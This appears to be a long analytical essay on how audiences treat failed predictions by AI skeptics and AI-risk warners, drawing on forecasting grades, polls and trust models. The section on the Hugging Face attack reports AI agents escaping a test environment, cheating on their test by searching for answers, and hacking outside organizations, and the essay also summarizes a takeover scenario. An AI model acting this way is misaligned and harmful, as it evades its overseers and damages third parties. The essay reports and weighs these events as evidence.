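Luu's choices sometimes helped Zitron and sometimes hurt him. The Reddit author had marked Zitron wrong because OpenAI did not collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu pointed out that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. But Luu left this prediction out of the score instead of counting it as a hit, because one of the two outcomes was almost certain. ChatGPT may also have tended to find the most quoted predictions, which are probably among the worst.

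Luu is also only one critic, he plainly dislikes Zitron's writing, and he expects that his own post contains errors. But he doesn't seem to favor AI enthusiasts. He also graded a set of predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts extremely fast progress, and found that 7% had come true, while Kurzweil claimed 86%.

The Argument reaches a similar conclusion by comparing what Zitron wrote in 2024 with what he wrote in 2026. He first argued that businesses were not using AI and that it would not become good enough to earn back its costs. Once many businesses were paying for it, he relied more on accusing AI companies of lying about their revenue. He changed his reasons but kept his conclusion, and a consistent listener would count that against him even if the bubble has now burst. Some of his readers reply that he always described the collapse as taking several years, with 2027 as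 his central guess.

### Panels that were too slow

People who don't criticize AI for a living have underestimated it too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters (people whose predictions had been unusually accurate in earlier contests) and 80 experts on AI and other possible global threats. Their forecasts included how well AI would do on several standard tests and when it would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

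The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in July 2025. FRI later calculated that the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to a gold medal by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. In 2026 FRI concluded that the typical member of a newer expert panel was also underestimating progress.

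These errors are more informative than most of the skeptics' because the forecasters gave probabilities and FRI set the tests in advance. But all four results depend on the speed of AI progress in the same three years, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. People can also underestimate how fast AI will improve without being complacent about it. FRI found that participants who worried more about AI's long-term dangers were not noticeably more accurate about its short-term progress.

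A panel can be wrong with almost no consequences for its members. FRI published group averages, so readers could not tell which participants had been furthest off. The institute announced the error itself, which probably helped its reputation for honesty. Its later panels may have lost some credibility with policymakers, but nobody seems to have asked policymakers about this.

### The charge of phony comfort

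In a December 2024 essay, Newton accused skeptics of offering "phony comforts" and tried to penalize them for reassuring people. Marcus replied, Newton defended the essay, and Marcus replied again.

In this second answer, Marcus denied that skeptics had ever said there was no progress. He said they had argued that each improvement was smaller than the last. This describes his own view fairly well, but Zitron had written that summer that generative AI could not do much more than it already did. Newton was attacking a group whose members had made different claims, and Marcus defended the group by stating the most moderate claim.

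Marcus also listed warnings that he thought had come true. He had said in 2016 that driverless cars would keep meeting unusual situations they could not handle, and in 2022 that chatbots would contribute to deaths, including suicides. In February 2024, the day after OpenAI presented its video generator Sora, he predicted that Sora would have trouble keeping track of objects. None of these predictions was reassuring, which supports his complaint that Newton had misdescribed him. He admitted one error, which was that computers had mastered Winograd schemas sooner than he expected. These schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret.

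Newton's essay is hard to treat as a penalty for a failed prediction because it appeared two weeks before o3, when reports of a slowdown were most persuasive and even the heads of Microsoft and Google were saying that progress had become harder. Newton thought the skeptics were wrong about where AI was going, but they had not yet been proven wrong.

Newton also kept listening to Marcus. Mind Matters quotes him as saying that the academic weight of Marcus's arguments had made Marcus "worth reading". Several other writers, including the journalism professor David Karpf and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane, took the skeptics' side. Marcus chose which reactions to quote, so we can't infer from them what most people thought, but they show that an attack can bring a forecaster public support as well as criticism.

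### What happened to the skeptics' standing

Nobody appears to have published figures on any AI skeptic's readership, invitations or trust both before and after a failed prediction. The available evidence consists of scattered figures and episodes, mostly from after the failures.

YesPress says that Marcus's newsletter has passed 103,000 subscribers, but gives no source. Even if the number is right, it is for a single date. The newsletter's list of posts, *Marcus on AI* (Marcus, 2026), allows a very small comparison. His announcement that the bubble might have popped drew 153 likes, and eight of the eleven other posts from the same four weeks drew more. The most popular, with 466, was about meeting Pope Leo XIV. Apparent vindication therefore brought no obvious increase in approval, but readers may not yet have seen it as vindication, and likes depend on many things besides belief.

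The press kept treating Marcus as an authority. In August 2025, when many people found GPT-5 disappointing, Fortune (2025) interviewed him about whether AI was a bubble. He said the disappointment should surprise nobody who had paid attention, because he had written in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. That prediction had failed in the short term, but it now served as a credential. The magazine published articles by him in April and May 2026.

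He also testified to a Senate committee in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out. But the senators wanted to hear about the dangers of AI, and he had not been proved wrong on that subject. Like Ehrlich's prizes, the invitation was for expertise on one subject, so it doesn't show that anyone forgave errors on another.

Zitron has written for *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian*. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* complains that *Vanity Fair* asked him only one question about his wrong predictions in an otherwise gentle interview, and that he brushed it off by saying he had learned a lot in the two years since. The blog would prefer journalists to interview more careful skeptics. If editors choose the best-known skeptic to represent that side, a failed prediction won't hurt that person's standing with them until a rival becomes equally well known.

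LeCun's case is the only evidence about funding. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company on the premise that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, and in early 2026 investors gave it about $1 billion. They did not hold the example of the table against him. But they were investing in a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and in a research program that may succeed whether or not his one remark on a podcast was right.

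### Readers who left and readers who stayed

Some listeners did penalize Zitron. A friend told Luu that he had given up on a podcast after someone said models had improved over the past year and Zitron replied, "have they?" Luu also quotes the programmer Juho Snellman, who once thought Zitron was just incompetent at economic analysis but came to believe he was deliberately deceiving people, because his errors all pointed in the same direction. Losing trust in someone's honesty is a much heavier penalty than losing confidence in their forecasts. But these are the reactions of a few people who know the technology well, and nobody has counted how many others share them.

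The people who stayed explained the failures in several ways. Luu found that some defenders denied Zitron had made the predictions. Others said that critics attacked his style and never his arguments, often in a forum discussion that already contained a detailed correction. Some said that a critic had refuted some points but ignored the rest, or asked why nobody was complaining about the AI enthusiasts who had also been wrong. A few insisted that models had not improved since 2023.

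Someone could defend Zitron's prediction of a financial collapse by saying "he's just early", as Tetlock's experts did with their own predictions, but that defense doesn't work for his claim that the models would stop improving.

Followers may also see less of the evidence than outsiders do. Luu cites Reddit users who said that moderators on Zitron's forum banned people who posted benchmark results showing progress, but Luu did not test this claim. If it is true, the readers whose trust would be most interesting to measure are the least likely to have heard about the failed predictions.

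Skeptics who stayed famous after a failed prediction may still have lost readers' trust. Public interest in AI grew enormously between 2022 and 2026, and it would have brought new readers to almost anyone who wrote about the subject. For example, if growing interest would have taken a newsletter from 40,000 subscribers to 80,000, but a failed prediction drove away a quarter of them, the newsletter would still have grown to 60,000, and the loss would be easy to miss. Some of those 60,000 may also enjoy the writing but no longer believe the forecasts.

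Peers sometimes soften their criticism later, and a study that measured reactions only once would miss that too. One critic published a forum post called *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, but later felt unsure that it had been a good idea and said that he and Marcus had "smoothed things over a bit".

The fall in AI shares will make it even harder to measure how much audiences penalized skeptics for their earlier failed predictions. Before the fall, Luu argued that even the bankruptcy of OpenAI and Anthropic would not make Zitron right about what the models can do. Readers who don't separate the companies' finances from the models' abilities may now trust him more on both. A survey that asked about each separately could detect this, but it would come too late to record what readers believed before November 2026.

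## AI warners' failed predictions and what they cost

Nobody can grade most warnings about AI yet. Some have no deadline, so they cannot fail, and others have deadlines still years away. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, said that machines smarter than people might arrive in five to 20 years, so nobody can fairly call him wrong before 2043. Amodei's warning of May 2025, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, runs until 2030.

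Three well-known forecasts predicted highly capable AI by the end of 2027. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", roughly a system as able as a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, is a scenario with two endings. In it, AI takes over its own development during 2027 and soon far surpasses people, and in one ending it kills almost everyone.

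In December 2026, none of the three forecasts had reached its end date. So far, people can check only the intermediate steps the forecasters expected, most of which concern what AI can do rather than the harm it causes.

### The 2025 predictions in AI 2027

Kokotajlo's group graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). For each measurable prediction, it compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality.

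| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025** | 85% | 74.5% |
| **Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025** | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| **Leading company worth $500 billion** | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| **Leading company's head start over US rivals** | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding forecast was the worst of these. The best score was 72% at the start, and it rose by only about a fifth as much as predicted. But many other forecasters were too optimistic about that test. Participants in a separate survey expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%, though they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher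 test scores, so believing in short timelines may have made the overestimate worse.

The 65% figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging all 15 equally would have given 75%, but the group averaged by category because seven of them concerned computing power. Later in 2026, AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase may be because the group had dropped the mid-2025 test scores, which included the bad miss on coding.

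The scenario's forecasters graded their own predictions and judged most of them to be on pace, though they admitted that one had already been true when they published it. In the later grading they found more errors. They had predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a single national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen. Their biggest error was predicting that the public would care more about AI, when the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. The scenario was also too reassuring about security. They had expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and disloyal employees, but they now doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic were secure against their own AI agents.

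The other two forecasts have produced fewer results. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Aschenbrenner's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. He was clearly wrong in expecting freely downloadable models to fall behind. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood also works on AI safety, so this criticism came from among the warners themselves. It still gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

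### Officials declare the warners wrong

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the warners had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the best model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but that several companies instead had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the statement in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

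Sacks was right that the companies were close together, and Kokotajlo's group later counted this among its own errors. But *AI 2027* predicted a take-off in 2027, so the lack of one by August 2025 could not refute it. Sacks did allow that the situation "could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). His colleague Sriram Krishnan was less careful and called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

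Sacks did not believe the warners even before GPT-5 gave him a better argument against them, so this was not the penalty for a failed prediction that it appears to be. In May 2025, three months before GPT-5, he said on a podcast that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but that people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as already suspecting "an agenda".

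Sacks soon went back to attacking motives, and in October 2025 he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would favor the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line and judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that by November Sacks was blaming public dislike of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". A charge of bad faith can do more damage than a charge of error because it gives listeners a reason to ignore the next warning, however good the evidence. It also doesn't require a failed prediction.

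A December 2025 article in *MIT Technology Review* drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reproduces the beginning of the article. Most of the interviewees said they expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year earlier. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish was relieved ("Thank God we have more time"). But the interviewees were not much less worried. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case for concern had never been that the danger was imminent, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that even 30 years would be short notice.

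Their answer is logically sound, since a danger can be real and arrive late. It is also convenient, like the "only the timing was off" defense that Tetlock heard from political experts. A consistent listener would accept it from people who had published a range of dates, but would be less generous to anyone who had demanded attention on the grounds that AGI was near and then treated the date as a detail. Toner added that estimates across the field had shortened dramatically over a longer period. Experts long expected AGI to take many decades, and most now expect it within about 20 years.

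The warners had lost influence in the White House, and Kokotajlo thought policy was getting worse. But they still had influence elsewhere. California had recently passed the first major American AI safety law, and some members of Congress were becoming interested in the risks of AGI.

### The charge that they were nearly always wrong

In March 2026, Casey Mock said the warners had been wrong "nearly without exception". He argued that the whole course of events they imagined, not just its timing, "keeps failing to materialize" because they expect politicians to respond sensibly to a good argument. His main example was Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who broke with Anthropic and turned to OpenAI after Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones.

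Marcus agreed, and added that the warners had harmed their own cause. He argued that when they insisted language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies free publicity and convinced the government that it had to have the technology.

Mock has a good case that the warners misjudged politics. But the passage Marcus quotes does not list forecasts and outcomes, and "nearly without exception" does not fit the most detailed record available. Progress at two thirds or three quarters of the predicted speed means the forecast was wrong, but that speed is much closer to the forecast than to no progress.

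In the same post, Marcus published part of an unfinished essay from the summer of 2025. In it he made his own forecast, calling it "laughable" to expect developers to solve all the main weaknesses of language models within three years (by 2028). He also wrote that he was hard-pressed to name any field in which language models truly acted without human intervention, a remark that held up poorly a year later.

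A broader version of the charge is that AI is the latest in a series of imaginary disasters. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* starts the series after the First World War, when writers across the West feared that new weapons would end civilization, and continues it through overpopulation, pollution and global warming. Civilization has survived them all, but the essay concedes that each prediction needs separate evaluation, and that some of the early writers correctly foresaw the mass bombing of cities but overestimated its effects. A listener can reasonably use this history to set a low starting probability for any predicted apocalypse, but it is poor evidence about the judgment of particular AI forecasters, who made none of the earlier predictions.

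### Whether anyone cried wolf

The villagers stopped listening to the boy who cried wolf because he reported a wolf that wasn't there. Many people in AI safety deny having done anything similar. In December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said there was a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing AI systems that did not end the world. But the documents that critics cite most often did not predict that those systems would, or give a date for a catastrophe. A 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause in training larger models, and a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of experts that year compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks from pandemics and nuclear war.

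In December 2024, an AI safety advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved false, and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of the advocate's followers were already worried about AI, so it could easily have missed some. The advocate also said that if AI capable of overpowering humanity did not exist within ten years, it would be fair to say that the movement had cried wolf.

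Proposed regulations are a better example of crying wolf. In 2023 the nonprofit The Future Society recommended strict rules, including outside audits, for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download, and no disaster followed. Such a proposal is not a prediction, since people can support precautions against unlikely events. But an audience may reasonably infer that its supporters think the danger is serious, and may discount their next proposal when nothing happens.

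The warners therefore have a good defense against the charge that they made false predictions of catastrophe. They may still have given the public a false impression of immediate danger, and we can't tell from the wording of their statements whether they did.

### Archives of failure

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, whose web address contains the phrase "boys who cried AI", lists forecasts by Hinton, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that put AI's arrival too early. Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to popularize the fear of extinction from AI, guessed in 2001 that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

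The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels each forecast either "closed (falsified)" or "open", with no label for forecasts that came true. A forecaster with ten failures on the list might have made 12 predictions or 200, so readers can learn little from the list about anyone's accuracy.

Most entries in the archive are not warnings, so filing them all under "cried AI" blames warners for other people's optimism. The investor Vinod Khosla expected technology to replace 80% of what doctors do, and Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, hoped that his son would never need a driver's license. Both were enthusiasts. Yudkowsky was also an enthusiast when he made his early forecasts. He wanted to bring about superhuman AI and began warning against it later. The entry closest to a dated warning of catastrophe is from the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that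 superhuman intelligence would be possible within 30 years and would end the human era shortly afterwards.

The archive also has no category for warners who, like the skeptics, underestimated how fast AI would progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has long worried about AI taking control, built an influential model in 2020 to estimate when AI would become transformative. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was about 200%.

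One-sided records exist for skeptics too, such as the collection of Zitron's predictions that critics have used. Someone who reads only one kind of list will think the people on it are unusually bad forecasters. If lists of false alarms are more common or more widely shared than lists of false reassurance, audiences will penalize false alarms more heavily even if they don't consider them worse.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

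In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (Pueyo, 2026) described the escape as "right on script" for the warners. Pueyo wrote that the agents were supposed to find software weaknesses for a test but looked for the answers on the internet instead. The attack took four days and more than 17,000 actions.

Warners quickly claimed vindication. Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about extinction risk, said that the failures Yudkowsky had predicted were "playing out in production" (Shapira (2026), in *OpenAI's BOMBSHELL Hack*). His July 31 livestream, *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (2026), included about 26 minutes of attacks on predictions that Marcus had made in 2022, as well as two appeals for donations to keep the show running.

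By September the criticism had spread well beyond the warners. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to be afraid. He compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are more. Anthropic had disclosed that its agents had hacked four other organizations, and Meta one case. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

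The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (September 30, 2026) accepted that the attacks had happened but blamed people for them. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to see what its models could do, and other companies had left agents unattended. Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at the RAND Corporation, told readers to treat forecasts of extinction as "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions. He and his colleagues had studied how AI might kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction, but concluded that anyone attempting it would face great obstacles.

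The attack is weaker evidence for either view than its supporters suggest. Many warners had predicted that companies would be careless, so human carelessness does not refute them. The attack also does not show that AI will cause extinction, since a skeptic who distrusts AI companies could have expected it too. Suppose a listener starts with equal confidence in the warners and the column, and thinks such an attack was 80% likely if the warners are right about AI and 60% likely if the column is. The listener should now give the warners a 57% chance of being right. The attack is much stronger evidence against anyone who had said that language models could not act for long without human help.

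No dated forecast had come true, but some warners gained access to politicians. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes a magazine report about Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but when he went to meet one member of Congress that September, about six dropped in to ask questions such as how much time was left. Kokotajlo testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI that fall. Mowshowitz shares many of the warners' fears and plainly enjoyed the change, but the meetings and the hearing don't depend on his interpretation.

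Other audiences hardly changed their views. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Captions and headlines in Fortune show that Sacks had left his government post by June, so his departure was not a penalty for what happened in July. In August he was still attacking proposals for federal testing of AI models, and in December Freedom Bunker praised him for seeing through Anthropic before everyone else.

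### Polls before and after

Public concern about AI rose in late 2025, even as officials were declaring the warners wrong. In December 2025, 63% of American voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. If failed predictions had made the public stop listening, concern should have fallen. People may have worried for reasons unrelated to the warners, such as their jobs or electricity bills, so the rise does not show that they trusted the warners more, but it does make a strong cry-wolf effect among the general public unlikely.

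Two Quinnipiac University polls that asked the same question offer the best comparison of opinion before and after the July attack. In March 2026, 55% of American adults said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). In late September, after the attack and Coxon's resignation, the figure was 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*). The difference is smaller than the March poll's margin of error alone.

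Opinion about the speed of AI also changed little, although here the questions differ. In January, 6 in 10 registered voters said the use of AI was moving too fast (Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026)). In a poll published in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

Another measure was already rising before the attack could have had much effect. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported on July 29 that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before. Pollsters had probably finished most or all of the interviews before OpenAI's disclosure the previous week. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole change between 2025 and late 2026 to the attack.

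The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week of the fall as in the whole previous year. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. The incidents seem to have made people who already disliked AI think about it more, without persuading many others to dislike it.

Questions about extinction give wildly different answers depending on their wording:

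| Poll, September–October 2026 | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| **Quinnipiac:** very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| **Politico:** at least a "moderate risk" of extinction | 63% |
| **ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos:** a "high risk" of extinction | 33% |

The Politico figures come from Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, which also reports that 17% thought extinction "almost certain". None of the three polls has a matching result from before July. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, so people distinguished hacking, which had just happened, from an outcome that had not.

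YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Both groups had lived through the same incidents and failed predictions, so political loyalty probably affected how they responded.

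These polls measure fear of AI, not whether people believe the warners more or less than before. Only 24% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, one group of forecasters that includes Amodei.

### Three skeptics and three warners

No survey measures the penalty directly, so the next best evidence is a comparison of individuals. The pairs below match forecasters roughly by type. LeCun and Hinton are prize-winning scientists who made confident remarks about a narrow ability. Marcus and Kokotajlo are independent critics of the industry who argue at length. Zitron and Amodei are prominent and have a commercial interest in AI's reputation, though on vastly different scales.

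| Forecaster and failed claim | Confidence | Deadline | Correction | Later standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LeCun, 2022:** models can't learn from text that an object moves with the table under it | Very high ("never") | None | Kept the broader claim | Raised about $1 billion for a company |
| **Hinton, 2016:** deep learning will outdo radiologists | Very high ("completely obvious") | 2021 | Said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly | Nobel Prize in 2024; leading warner |
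| **Marcus, 2022:** deep learning is near its limits | Hedged in the text, not in the headline | None | Later dated the slowdown to after GPT-4's training | Senate testimony in 2023; regular press interviews |
| **Kokotajlo, 2025:** coding score of 85% | Moderate (part of a scenario) | Mid-2025 | Published grades and revised dates | Senate testimony in 2026 |
| **Zitron, 2024:** generative AI can't do much more | High | None | Little | Large audience |
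| **Amodei, 2025:** AI will write 90% of code | High | September 2025 | Said it had come true inside Anthropic | Runs a company that raised $91 billion |

None of the six obviously lost position, but their careers depended on much more than their failed claims. Hinton's Nobel Prize, for example, recognized research from the 1980s, and investors in Anthropic were buying a share of its revenue.

The clearest difference is that all three warners gave deadlines and none of the skeptics did, which makes the warners' errors easier to establish. But deadlines did not consistently lead to more candid corrections. Kokotajlo's group publishes a record of how its forecasts have changed, and added to that record in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and again later that year. Hinton conceded that he had been wrong about the timing. Amodei, however, replaced a prediction about code in general with one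 about code at his own company and some of its customers.

The choice of people could easily have produced this result. All six are famous, and a forecaster whose career ended after a failed prediction would not have come to mind. Replacing Amodei with Aschenbrenner would also change the table, adding a warner whose investment fund shrank to $10 billion after heavy losses in July 2026, according to a report that Shapira links to. But those losses came from bad investments, and his AGI forecast had not yet failed.

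Some of the claims also represent their category better than others. Hinton was not warning of danger in 2016, and many programmers would have welcomed what Amodei described. Audiences may forgive a failed promise more or less easily than a failed warning, and the table can't separate the two. The errors also differ in size. AI did eventually pass 85% on Kokotajlo's coding test, whereas LeCun had said "never" about something that happened within about a year.

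The comparison also depends on its date. By December 2026, warners could cite the attack on Hugging Face and skeptics the fall in AI shares. A year earlier, when GPT-5 had disappointed people and the White House was mocking "doomers", the warners would probably have looked weaker in the same table.

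## What unequal penalties reward each camp for doing

Forecasters have a reason to lean toward whichever error audiences penalize less, and the ratio of the two penalties determines how far they should lean.

### The reporting threshold

Suppose a source privately thinks that an event has probability *p* and must either warn of it or reassure people. Let *F* be the penalty for a false alarm and *M* the penalty for a miss, which here means reassurance followed by the event. A warning will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*F*. The expected penalty for reassurance is *pM*. Warning is the cheaper choice when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when

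*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

A source minimizes its expected penalty by warning only when it thinks the probability of harm is above a threshold. That threshold is 50% if audiences penalize false alarms and false reassurance equally, 75% if they penalize false alarms three times as heavily, and 25% if they penalize false reassurance three times as heavily.

In the British experiment with ten seasons of forecasts, participants penalized the two kinds of error nearly equally. If a source faced only those penalties, its threshold for warning would be about 47%, and it would have little reason to lean toward alarm or reassurance. Forecasters who depend on one camp's readers may face much more unequal penalties.

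A warner whose readers would blame her three times as heavily for a miss as for a false alarm has a threshold of 25% for warning of a disaster. A skeptic whose readers would blame him three times as heavily for a false alarm as for a miss has a threshold of 75%. If both conclude from the same evidence that AI has a 40% chance of causing a particular disaster by a stated date, she will warn and he will reassure, so they will seem to disagree completely even though their estimates are identical.

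A listener who knows both thresholds and knows that the experts share an estimate learns only that the estimate is between 25% and 75%. If the listener began by thinking every probability equally likely, the average stays at 50% after the experts speak. A listener who doesn't know the thresholds may do worse and conclude that the experts disagree.

Statements that go against the speaker's own audience are more informative. The skeptic would warn only if his estimate were above 75%, and the warner would call a fear overblown only if hers were below 25%. But listeners may not give such statements the extra weight they deserve. In the Arkansas experiment with gremlins, many people distrusted even a perfectly reliable all-clear when it came from a group known for false alarms.

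The public debate can become lopsided even if forecasters don't calculate any of this. Someone who sincerely believes 90% will attract readers who want warnings, and someone who sincerely believes 5% will attract readers who want reassurance. Their statements would look the same as those of the two people who believe 40%, so one-sided statements alone don't show that anyone is adjusting what they say to suit their readers.

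### Floods and the trust a warning uses up

The formula assumes that forecasters want to avoid penalties for selfish reasons. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, consider a forecaster who only wants to limit flood damage. Errors still matter to this forecaster because they change how people respond to the next warning.

This is the model in which a community's preparedness is half memory of past floods and half trust in the warning system. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and changes after each warning or flood. It stays the same when forecasters correctly say nothing. The researchers compared three assumptions about how much trust each outcome gains or loses:

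| Assumption | Correct warning | False alarm | Missed flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost the same | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| False alarms cost more | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Misses cost more | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

The simulation generated a river's highest flow in each of 1,000 years and issued a warning whenever the forecast chance of a flood passed a set threshold. Acting on a warning cost a little. A warning cut a flood's damage to 20% of what it would otherwise have been in a fully prepared community, and to about 45% in a half-prepared one. The researchers ran the simulation 250 times with different thresholds to find the one that kept total losses lowest.

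The best threshold was higher when false alarms destroyed more trust than missed floods did. This assumption mattered more when the forecasts were accurate. With an eightfold difference in penalties, the simple formula would set the threshold at 89% or 11%, depending on which error was penalized more, but in the simulations the best threshold stayed within the range where warnings matched floods well. A forecaster who rarely warns can't prevent much damage, however much people trust the warnings.

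False alarms did harm even when people could respond to them for free. Sawada and colleagues show one simulation run in which a series of false alarms between years 430 and 440 wore down the community's trust. Forecasters correctly warned of a severe flood in year 452, but the flood did more damage than it would have if preparedness had depended on memory alone.

A public-spirited forecaster can have a good reason to hold back a warning that an audience would punish. The same could be true of someone who thinks AI is dangerous and expects to need the public's attention more in five years than today. People who adjust their warnings to their audience may not be doing it to protect themselves.

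The size of the effect is guesswork, though, because the researchers chose the 0.8 to see what would happen rather than basing it on a measurement. Their model also makes trust unusually hard to regain after a false alarm. A source that loses 0.8 needs eight correct warnings to recover, whereas a consistent listener would also restore some trust each time the source stayed quiet and nothing happened.

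### The same forecast, opposite advice

People who hear only "act" or "don't worry" can't separate the source's estimate of the risk from its threshold for giving a warning. If the source gives a probability instead, they can apply their own threshold. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested how much difference this makes.

In their first study, 240 students at two American universities each played 100 rounds of a game. In every round, a player could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half of the players and 75 for the others. The chance of a loss varied from round to round and averaged 50%. To keep the most tokens on average, a player should pay whenever the chance of a loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss, which is 25% for the first group and 75% for the second. At a 40% chance, the first group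 should pay and the second should take the risk, so the same forecast can justify opposite advice for different people.

Some players saw the probability for each round, some saw only advice ("take the cost" or "take the risk"), some saw both and some saw neither. The table gives the share of decisions that were best given the forecast. The default is the best choice for someone who knows only the 50% average.

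| Cost of protection | Best choice | Neither | Advice | Probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 tokens | Take the risk (default) | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| 75 tokens | Pay | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| 25 tokens | Pay (default) | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| 25 tokens | Take the risk | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |

Probabilities worked much better than advice when the forecast warranted a change in behavior, but slightly worse when the advice was to do what people would have done anyway.

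Past errors help explain the gap. As players saw more forecasts turn out wrong, they became less likely to follow a forecast that called for abandoning the default, but no less likely to follow one that agreed with the default. Bolton and Katok suggest that people who lose faith in a forecast go back to what they would do without one. Based on the paper's coefficients, each earlier error cut the odds of following a call for change by about 5% when players could see a probability and about 9% when they saw only advice. A second study found little sign that explaining how the advice was calculated could replace giving the probability.

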